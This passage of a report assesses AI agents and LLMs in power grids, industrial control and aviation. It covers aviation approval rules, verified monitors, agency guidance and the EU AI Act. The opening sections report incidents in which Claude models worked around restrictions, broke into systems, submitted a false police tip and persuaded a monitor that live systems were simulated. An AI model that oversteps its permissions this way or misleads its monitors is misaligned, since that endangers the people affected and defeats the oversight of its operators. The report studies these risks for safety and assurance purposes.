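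Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later tightened the test environments, set requirements for outside partners and added tests for the behaviours it had missed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

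Newer models behave better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Supervising an agent with another model had mixed results. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviours in the incidents. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's argument that the systems were simulated. Coded locks like those in the simulated control room do not have this weakness.

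### Workarounds during ordinary tasks

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October are closer to everyday work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories, in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

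In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder and claimed it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

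Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", its term for working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be completed as given. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

### What carries over to infrastructure

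None of these agents was operating infrastructure. Kiro interrupted a tool for viewing bills, and Anthropic's cases came from tests and internal use. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and no utility would instruct a maintenance agent to attack anything.

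The incidents also don't give utilities a usable failure rate. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The British test found unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. These figures count different things, and many of the 141,006 runs may never have reached the internet, but the gap shows that an average over many tests is a poor guide to any particular situation.

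An agent that keeps trying after it is blocked is more worrying in a plant than on a website. A control system may block a command to close a circuit breaker because a crew is working on the line. A person who knows this stops and calls the crew. An agent that treats the block as an obstacle might try another command, another account or another breaker. A forecasting model can't do this because it has no other way to act.

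An agent could also mistake a live plant for a test. Utilities train staff on simulators that imitate the control room, and a careful utility would test an agent on one first. A more realistic simulator makes for a better test, but is harder for the agent to tell apart from the real plant. Telling the agent which one it is operating would help only if that information were correct, and would not isolate the simulator from live equipment. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

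### A forecaster and an agent on the same grid

Consider an invented city whose demand will peak at 1,000 megawatts tomorrow. A load forecaster predicts the peak, and ordinary software rejects any prediction below 600 megawatts because demand has not been that low at the daily peak for years. The worst forecast that can get through, at least for reliability, is therefore 600 megawatts. (A forecast that is too high mostly wastes money on generators that nobody needs.)

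Operators schedule 600 megawatts of generation and hold another 150 in reserve, which leaves them 250 short of demand. But demand rises over several hours, and they can see the increase on their meters. If they start or buy another 200 megawatts in time, they have to cut off only 50 megawatts of customers for, say, two hours.

Suppose an agent holds the credentials for the 40 breakers that supply the city, each carrying 25 megawatts. It could open all of them with a single script. The whole city would lose power within seconds, and staff would need perhaps six hours to check the equipment and restore supply.

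| Worst single output | Demand cut off | Duration | Electricity not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast too low, operators find 200 megawatts | 50 MW | 2 hours | 100 MWh |
| Forecast too low, operators find nothing | 250 MW | 2 hours | 500 MWh |
| Agent opens all 40 breakers | 1,000 MW | 6 hours | 6,000 MWh |
| Agent whose account can open one breaker a day | 25 MW | 6 hours | 150 MWh |

In the first row, the agent's worst output does 60 times as much damage as the forecaster's. The agent could also close a breaker and energise a line under repair, although locks and earthing at the site should protect the crew. The difference comes mainly from the agent's access, since one restriction in the last row brings its worst output close to the forecaster's. The restriction has to cover the whole day, because an agent that can open only one breaker per command can still black out the city with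 40 commands.

The risk also depends on how often the worst case happens. If the forecaster makes its worst error once in 1,000 days, the average loss is 0.1 megawatt-hours a day. The unrestricted agent does no more harm than that if it opens all the breakers less than once in 60,000 days, which a good model might achieve. But by the statistical rule used above for backdoors, an operator would need about 180,000 simulated days without such a failure, nearly 500 years, to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. For the restricted agent, 4,500 days would be enough. Tighter permissions therefore reduce both the damage and the evidence the operator needs, though simulated days count only if the agent behaves the same way on the real grid.

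### What tighter permissions cost

Security engineers call this approach least privilege, which means each account gets only the access its job requires. *Unintended Action by a Model-Based Agent*, a threat description from the open-source finance foundation FINOS, recommends it for the tools an AI system can call. The description covers accidental mistakes by agents as well as the hijacked agents discussed earlier.

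How much less useful an agent becomes when its access is restricted depends on how many of its jobs need that access. Suppose a utility's agent handles 100 jobs a day, of which 70 require only reading records, 25 require changing a maintenance schedule and 5 require switching equipment. With read-only access it can finish 70 jobs, and with permission to change schedules as well it can finish 95. Withholding the switching credentials, which carry most of the danger, therefore stops it from finishing only 5% of the jobs. If the agent drafts those five switching plans and an engineer spends 12 minutes checking and carrying out each one, the restriction adds an hour of work a day for the engineer.

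On a stormy day with 200 switching jobs, the same procedure takes 40 hours of engineers' time while customers wait for power. An agent with switching credentials would be most useful on such a day, but it would also face unusual conditions that its tests may not have covered. Many grids already use conventional automation to isolate faults and reconnect customers by fixed rules. The utility could extend that automation to more of the network and use the agent to plan the jobs that the rules don't cover.

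An agent can also use credentials it finds to gain access that nobody granted it. Mythos 5 entered the security company with credentials that its malicious package had collected, and Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from the company it attacked. A utility that gives an agent a read-only account but leaves an administrator's password in a maintenance log has in effect given the agent that password too. The utility therefore has to check which systems the agent can reach over the network and which documents it can read, as well as what its account allows.

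As with hijacked models, restrictions do little about wrong advice. In the city example, if an engineer opens the wrong breaker on a read-only agent's recommendation, customers lose 150 megawatt-hours of electricity, the same as if the agent had opened it itself.

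## Aviation approval of machine learning

Restricting a model's access limits the damage it can do, but the operator still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators have given the most explicit description of the evidence needed to show this for a trained model. They wrote most of their guidance for small, single-purpose models, and an LLM can meet only part of it.

### Why tracing code to requirements no longer works

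Engineers who write conventional aircraft software start with a list of requirements and trace each piece of code back to one of them. Any code that serves no requirement has to be explained or removed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a standard that these two industry bodies are drafting, explains that this fails for machine learning because nobody can trace a model's weights, which are set during training, to individual requirements.

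The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance, in which the developer provides evidence about the data, the training process and the performance of the finished model. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds that the amount of evidence should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system.

Aviation engineers already grade software this way. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, level C is for software whose failure could, for example, significantly increase the crew's workload, and level E is for software that has no effect on safety. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says such levels make safety evidence portable between products and companies, and argues that AI agents need something similar because skill at a task is no longer enough to show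 that an agent can be trusted.

### The rules so far

EASA published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, drawing on two neural network research projects. A fuller concept paper followed in March 2024, covering AI that assists people (level 1 in EASA's separate scale of autonomy) and AI that acts under human oversight (level 2). Neither document is law. EASA published the first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They contain general specifications, which a second proposal will adapt to particular areas of aviation.

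| Document | Status | Scope | Treatment of LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft from June 2026; comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and automation with little or no human involvement | In scope, with strict limits for off-the-shelf models |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, for autonomy levels 1 and 2 | Leaves generative AI for later |
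| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised models that stay fixed in service, up to software level C | Excludes models trained by reinforcement learning, as most current LLMs are |
| The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap | First version published in 2024 | Principles and plans for developing approval methods | No approval criteria for LLMs |

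*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the proposed rules. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the second proposal was due in 2026.

The joint standard is late too. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December. Issue 1 leaves out information security, which a separate report will assess, so a model that met the whole standard would still need other evidence that it can withstand an attack.

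EASA has had some trouble classifying LLMs. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives them as an example of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicit logic. This is odd, because an LLM is a neural network that learned from data. EASA's newest draft covers LLMs, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. The draft would allow off-the-shelf models only where a failure has limited consequences, and only after careful performance tests.

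The US roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

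### Requirements and the operational design domain

A small vision model could find the runway in camera images during landing. An LLM could read NOTAMs, the official notices to pilots about closed runways, broken lights and other hazards, and list those that affect a particular flight.

Learning assurance begins with requirements. The vision model's requirements can be numerical, such as locating the runway's edges to within a fraction of a degree in 99.9% of images. A requirement for the LLM, such as "List every notice that affects the flight", is harder to test because experts may disagree about which notices do. The operator can settle this by having experts label examples. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) used two independent reviewers for this. This step is therefore possible for both systems, although the LLM's requirements will probably be less precise.

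The developer then defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the model was built for. According to the blog post, EASA treats it as a substitute for tracing code. Nobody can show which requirement produced a given output, but the developer can show that the output came from conditions within the domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the domain into two parts. The first is a list of parameters and their ranges, such as altitude and visibility. The second is a description of how the parameters depend on each other, as landing speed depends on the weather. Experts find these dependencies very hard to write down in advance.

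Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, build the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

and x is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and only two recorded flights are at all similar to the current one. If they score 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the flight is inside. If they score 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 0.28, and the system should hand over to the pilots.

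This works for the vision model because altitude and visibility are numbers. An ordinary program could check that a NOTAM is in English, is under 300 words and concerns one of 50 airports, but not that the LLM can handle its meaning. Another neural network could first convert the text into numbers, but Christensen and colleagues avoid neural networks for this job because such a network would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. The LLM can therefore only partly meet this step. The step becomes easy if the operator limits the input to a few coded fields, but an ordinary program could then do most of the LLM's task.

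### Data management and training

The developer must show that the data is accurate and represents the whole operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers keep training and test data separate so that a model cannot pass by memorizing the training data. For the vision model, showing that the data is representative is laborious but possible. The team can count how many images it has of each runway at dusk or in rain, and arrange more flights where there are too few.

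An operator cannot do this for an LLM whose pretraining data is secret. Past NOTAMs are public, so the pretraining data may include the test notices, along with discussions of what they meant. Testing only on notices issued after the developer finished training avoids this problem, but it does not show that the training text was accurate or free of planted material. An operator that fine-tunes the model can document the fine-tuning data, but this covers only the last and smallest part of the model's training.

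The training step requires a record of the kind of model chosen, its settings and the reasons for both. The vision team has these records, while an LLM's developer usually keeps them private. Approval may still be possible, because a developer could give a regulator confidential access to records it withholds from customers. EASA suggests that regulators consider what documentation and audit access they need, and what they should leave to independent assessors. But a developer with millions of office customers has little commercial reason to open its records for a few airlines.

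### Verifying the model and its implementation

Before deployment, independent testers measure the trained model's accuracy on unseen data and look for small changes in the input that cause large changes in the output. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, led by Airbus Protect and two partners, on practical methods for this work. For a small network, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no input change below a certain size will alter the answer. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such proofs face severe difficulties with large pretrained models, because of the models' size and because nobody can fully specify correct behaviour. Testers can still measure an LLM's accuracy, but this statistical evidence only partly satisfies the testing step.

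The model installed on an aircraft may differ from the one that was trained, because engineers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on a small computer. EASA's guidance therefore treats verifying the installed model as a separate step from testing the trained one. For the vision model, a team can run the same images through both versions and examine every case where the outputs differ. The hardware needs approval too. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* analysed whether graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks, could comply with existing guidance for aircraft electronics, and identified several challenges.

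An operator that downloads an LLM's weights can make the same comparison, though it needs far more powerful hardware. If the LLM runs behind an API, the operator cannot complete this step because it doesn't know how the developer has rounded the weights or which chips the model runs on, and either may change without notice. A remote LLM may also respond too slowly. For systems with tight time limits, *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance.

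### Monitoring and changes in service

After approval, the operator has to detect when the model leaves its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues add that a model can fail inside that domain too. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in few of the training images. Similarly, for the vision model, an unfamiliar airport is outside the domain, while an unusual pattern of runway lights can occur inside it. A monitor that checks only the list of permitted airports would miss the unusual lights.

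An LLM's operator can log inputs, count corrections by staff and watch for new kinds of notice. Configuration management, which means keeping track of the exact version in use, is harder. SAE and EUROCAE regard a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not, and their draft rules out learning in service. If the supplier replaced the LLM with a new version, that version would be unqualified. Operators can avoid this problem by downloading the weights, and a contract that guarantees access to one version for many years might also avoid it.

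### How many clean trials an operator needs

Since nobody can inspect a model's weights and see that it will work, much depends on testing. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

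This is the rule used earlier for backdoors and for the breaker-switching agent. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, an operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the operator would then need about 47,000 trials in total.

Airliners have stricter targets for their most dangerous failures. The table applies the rule to the usual targets for an assumed fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

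| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Clean flight hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous (level B) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These targets apply to whole systems, including their backups, so a single component can fail more often. Testing alone cannot support levels A and B, so for conventional software regulators rely on a disciplined development process instead. SAE and EUROCAE stop at level C as a precaution because machine learning is new. Level C is also roughly the highest level that direct testing can support in a reasonable time.

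The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 of them in under 17 minutes, but successive images of one runway are nearly identical. If a test set has m images from each landing, and ρ measures how strongly the outcomes within a landing are correlated, the number of images is worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 100 landings, 300 images from each and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 images are worth 199 trials, and the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 0.01%. The NOTAM assistant has the same problem if one closed runway generates dozens of similar notices.

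Operators can collect realistic trials safely by running a model alongside the existing system without acting on the model's output. EASA calls this "shadow operations" in its newest draft, according to the blog post. The method suits the vision model because the aircraft's recorded position shows afterwards where the runway was. For the NOTAM assistant, an expert has to judge each answer. At two minutes per notice, 30,000 notices would take 1,000 hours.

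### What a new version or an attacker does to the evidence

Those 1,000 hours provide evidence about one model with one prompt. A new prompt or model version will change some answers, and the old trials do not show whether the new answers are right. If 60 of the 30,000 answers have changed meaning, experts can check those in two hours. But an LLM's wording varies freely, so somebody must first decide which of the thousands of reworded answers still mean the same thing. If experts have to reread all 30,000 and the supplier updates the model four times a year, they will spend 4,000 hours a year, about two full-time jobs.

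Rerunning the same test also makes it less reliable. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which fails exactly once in 10,000 trials. A given prompt has a 5% chance of a clean run through 30,000 notices. If the prompts fail on different notices, the chance that at least one of them has a clean run is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the team will naturally choose that one. The operator should therefore select the prompt on one set of notices and test it on another, which needs fresh expert labels. Small models are also vulnerable to this mistake, since a team can train 20 vision models and keep the luckiest. They usually change less often, though, and only when their owner decides.

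Hodge and colleagues point out that developers often assume training, test and real-world data come from the same distribution. An attacker breaks this assumption on purpose. If a share a of real messages are attacks, the overall failure rate is

(1 − a) × p(ordinary) + a × p(attack)

If the system fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, and half of attacks succeed, the overall failure rate is about 6 in 10,000, six times the rate measured in testing. Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the attack rate as a fixed property of the airport or airline. An attacker can send nothing for a year and then send a message on the day when a failure would do the most harm.

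Extra random tests do very little to find rare wording that makes the LLM ignore a closed runway, just as they do little to find a backdoor's trigger. If one notice in a billion contains such wording, a test of 30,000 notices has a 0.003% chance of including one. The vision model has the same problem, since somebody could paint markings near a runway that cause it to misjudge the edges. That attacker would need access to the airfield and markings that work from a moving aircraft. Text that reaches an LLM is usually easier to alter, although an official NOTAM has to pass through an authorised office first.

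### The case for keeping generative AI out

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in 2025 that "GenAI is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems" (quoted in Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, *Assured Autonomy*, 2026). She was writing about weapons, and wanted to ban the use of generative AI to control or guide them until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations.

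Dai and colleagues extend the argument to other systems. An LLM produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, but a power grid or an aircraft needs actions that always obey physical limits, which instructions in a prompt do not enforce. Good average performance is also weak evidence of safety, because most harm comes from rare situations in which several things go wrong together. They argue that giving an LLM control increases the risk of catastrophe when nobody can model, bound and monitor rare failures.

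The learning-assurance steps support much of the case for approving a machine learning system in aviation. An LLM behind an API has no fixed version, no training data that the operator can inspect, and no clear operational design domain. An operator who let it control an aircraft directly would therefore have almost nothing but test scores to show a regulator.

But other kinds of machine learning also make unpredictable errors. Nobody can predict which image a small vision model will misread, yet the draft standard would admit it up to level C if its error rate is low enough within known conditions. Highly engineered, specialised systems also have rare, dangerous failures. Dai and colleagues themselves mention a December 2025 recall of Waymo's self-driving cars, which could pass stopped school buses because of a software fault. The stronger reason to treat LLMs differently is that their operators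 can't define the operating conditions precisely enough, or keep the model stable enough, for a measured error rate to mean much.

A ban can also do harm if the existing system is poor. In 2017 an Air Canada crew who had missed or forgotten a NOTAM about a closed runway at San Francisco nearly landed on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. An assistant that put such notices at the top of the list could prevent accidents even if it sometimes made mistakes, provided crews still read the rest. According to the blog post, EASA's draft would let a system with a proven net safety benefit qualify one assurance level lower than usual, except where failure could be catastrophic. Nobody has yet shown such a benefit for an LLM in the cockpit.

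### A verified monitor around an unverified model

Zheng and colleagues accept that nobody can verify a large pretrained model, and propose verifying the parts of the system around it. In Simplex, the design they favour, a high-performance controller normally runs the system and may contain learned components. A monitor checks for danger and, if necessary, switches control to a simpler, verified controller. LLMs may help interpret a situation or draft a plan, but don't control the machine directly.

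Suppose an LLM plans the route of a drone that inspects power lines, and the drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. It descends at no more than 10 metres a second, the monitor needs half a second to react, and the backup controller can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The monitor must take over at a height of

30 + 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 45 metres

If the monitor, the brakes and the height reading work, the drone cannot go below 30 metres whatever the LLM does. The proof holds even if the LLM hallucinates, follows an injected prompt or contains a backdoor, and it still holds if the model is replaced. The operator doesn't need 30,000 trials of the LLM to support it, though the monitor and backup still need testing. A poor LLM would only make the backup take over more often and leave more inspections unfinished.

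This is a convincing answer to Cummings where it applies, but it depends on several conditions, including that the monitor receives correct data. If the altimeter reads 20 metres too high, the drone can come within 10 metres of the ground even though the monitor is working correctly. Zheng and colleagues also warn that information can get lost between components. If a vision model assigns only a 70% probability to an area being clear but outputs only "clear", the monitor will process that output as if it were certain.

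The rule must also cover the specific danger. A minimum height does not stop the drone from hitting a pylon, so the engineers need another rule and a reliable map. The system also needs a safe action to switch to. A drone can hover or land, and an aircraft can usually abandon an approach and try again, but a grid operator restoring power after a blackout may have no safe way to wait.

The monitor must be simple enough to verify. If it is another LLM, the operator faces the same verification problem again. Results from the simulated nuclear control room suggest that the protection ordinary guardrails provide may also depend on the model they surround. *Watchdogs and Oracles* proposes that LLMs could help engineers write monitoring rules, but says engineers can't accept those rules without checking them. It adds that regulators would have to recognise evidence gathered during operation as a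 complement to evidence from before approval. EASA's draft moves in this direction with an independent system that takes over the role of a watchful human.

### When no rule can check the answer

The NOTAM assistant is harder to protect in this way. NOTAMs have coded fields as well as free text. For example, the code QMRLC means a closed runway. An ordinary program could check that every notice with this code appears in the LLM's list. If any were missing, the program could show the pilots all the original notices. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* examines defences based on coded fields.

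But the free text might add that the closed runway is available with two hours' notice, and the LLM might omit or misstate this. The program can confirm that the list mentions the closure, but it can't check whether the summary describes the exception correctly without interpreting the text as well as the LLM is supposed to. A verified monitor therefore works much better for physical limits than for the meaning of a document, which is where operators most want to use LLMs.

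EASA says that tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs, but a tool whose unchecked output affects safety should be qualified to match the risk. An LLM that drafts a maintenance report could be exempt if an engineer checks every statement against the records. The engineer has to actually do the checking, and EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

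Cummings and the supporters of verified monitors therefore agree that an LLM should not make the final decision on a dangerous action, but the supporters of monitors would let it make suggestions that verified software can refuse. The monitor supporters' position is better for actions with clear physical limits and a safe fallback. Without those, an operator cannot offer equivalent proof, and Cummings's caution is justified until somebody finds another way to bound an LLM's errors.

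## The 2025 guidance for industrial control systems and the EU AI Act

Aviation's approval process does not cover water systems or power grids. Their operators can use voluntary guidance from security agencies and, in the European Union, must follow the AI Act, a general law on AI.

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), two other US agencies, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

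### Where models sit in an industrial network

The guidance uses the Purdue model, a common way to group the devices in an industrial network by how close they are to the physical equipment. The table applies the model to a water utility and adds the typical uses of AI that CISA and ASD's ACSC list for each level.

| Level | Example at a water utility | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure gauges and pumps | None, but the readings can train models elsewhere |
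| 1: local controllers | A small computer that starts a pump when pressure drops | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: supervision of one process | The operators' screens for a pumping station | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: supervision of the whole site | A database of readings from every station | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
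| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, purchasing and e-mail | LLMs and agents for office processes, and analysis of exported plant data |

The agencies describe predictive models as typically found at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. This description is not based on a survey, and it does not forbid other arrangements. The document search at Diablo Canyon fits it. The LLM crew in the simulated nuclear control room did level 2 work, which is one reason that experiment is so far from current practice.

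A model's level indicates what it can reach over the network, but not how much harm its advice can do. If an LLM at level 4 drafts a work order with the wrong valve number, a technician may close that valve at level 0 even if there is no electronic connection between the two levels.

### The judgement on safety decisions

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Safety here means physical safety, such as keeping a boiler from exploding. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, giving operators false information.

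The sentence is about making a decision, so it does not rule out using an LLM to inform the person who makes it. The agencies cite no error rates, and LLMs have improved in the year since. But their conclusion seems right for now, for the same reasons that LLMs are hard to approve in aviation.

The agencies also warn that predictive models can be as opaque as LLMs, lose accuracy as a plant changes, and distract staff with false alarms. They advise operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. When faults are rare, even an accurate model can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model checks a pump every minute and is right 99.9% of the time, but raises a false alarm on the other 0.1% of checks. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, it would raise about 526 false alarms. If the pump has two real faults that year and the model catches both, only 2 of its 528 alarms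 are real, and staff would soon learn to ignore the model.

### Which controls address LLMs in particular

The agencies prefer one-way data transfer, in which the plant network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent way back in. A hijacked model then can't send commands to the plant's pumps. This works for any model, but it matters most for an LLM agent, which could attempt many more kinds of action than a forecasting model. An injected instruction can still travel out of the plant to the model in an operator's note, and a person can still act on the model's bad advice. One-way transfer also rules out direct control, so a task-specific model that adjusts a pump every few seconds has to run inside the plant network and needs other protection.

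The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. This advice applies to any model. With a task-specific model, the person usually checks a number against other instruments, whereas with an LLM they may have to reread the source documents.

Operators should test a new system first on test equipment, next on a realistic copy of the plant with real controllers attached, and only then in the plant itself. An LLM needs the same stages, but its operator may have to repeat them whenever the developer changes the model.

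Operators should set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to ordinary automation or manual control. This suits a task-specific model that outputs a number, such as a predicted pressure, because software can compare it with the measured value. When a language model's summary leaves out a condition, there is no number to compare, so the omission would never trigger the fallback.

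Of the five controls, **vendor disclosure** does the most to address the problem of using a model that someone else trained. The agencies tell operators to demand a list of software components, details of where the vendor's models run, and a warning if the vendor discovers that its AI can give improper advice. They also suggest contracts that let operators switch off AI features and decide whether the vendor may train on their data. An operator that buys an LLM product needs this information, most of which it would already have if it had trained its own model. However, the vendor may not know what was in the base model's training data.

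The agencies give surprisingly little attention to prompt injection. They name it as a risk specific to AI, but their remedies are mostly general ones, such as access controls, logging, inspection of prompts and outputs, and tests by simulated attackers. They do advise logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of users and ordinary machines. In the Amazon case, where staff said the coding agent had the same permissions as its user, that would at least make it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's afterwards.

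The guidance also has a weakness in its worked example, in which a fictional company considers using a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the company lists is that a wrong prediction could lead it to replace equipment too early. It omits the risk of a missed failure, which could be much more expensive and, for some generators, dangerous.

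The agencies describe every action in the guidance as voluntary. They note that current international AI standards are mostly suited to IT. They refer operators to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and list three documents from the European standards body ETSI, telling operators to judge how far the ETSI documents apply to OT. The guidance gives operators a sensible checklist, but it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or how much testing is enough.

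### When AI in infrastructure is high-risk under EU law

The EU AI Act is binding. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks, and general-purpose models, which include LLMs, according to their capabilities. Among permitted systems, those the Act classes as high-risk face the strictest rules.

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

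Much therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified in July. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

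The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the concept to particular systems.

| System | Draft classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network | High-risk | Acts as a safety component |
| Real-time translation between a transport control centre and drivers | High-risk | Contributes to safe operation |
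| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | Supports critical functions |
| Forecast of electricity demand | Not high-risk | Separate systems handle safety |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems work independently |
| AI help with a technical guide for network maintenance | Not high-risk | No direct safety function |

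The classification depends on a system's purpose, not on whether it is an LLM. The translation tool could well be a language model, and the pressure sensor would probably use a small trained model.

The draft also narrows the high-risk category. It covers only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same pump controller can be high-risk at one water company but not at a neighbouring one. It excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, and AI in the nuclear parts of nuclear plants, which fall under other EU law. A European version of Diablo Canyon's document search would therefore fall outside this part of the Act. A detector of electricity theft would very likely fall outside it too, because theft is not a physical danger.

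The draft is stricter for agents. The provider must assess AI components that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into a planner, a checker and a tool-caller that each look harmless. Human approval alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, but it can help show that the system only does narrow or preparatory work, which the Act can exempt.

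Some of the Commission's distinctions are hard to follow. It classes the anomaly detector in the table as high-risk, but not another one for the grid whose findings a human operator checks, because that one merely enriches the operator's decision. Yet the high-risk detector also supports human decisions. The Commission likewise excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because their link to harm is not direct, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. In the invented city with a peak of 1,000 megawatts, a low forecast could leave customers who use 250 megawatts without power. An outage on that scale can endanger people who rely on medical equipment, so the exclusion is debatable.

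These boundaries may still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the new definition became law, and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the final version is due by the end of the year.

### What a provider has to show

The Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee it. A utility that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

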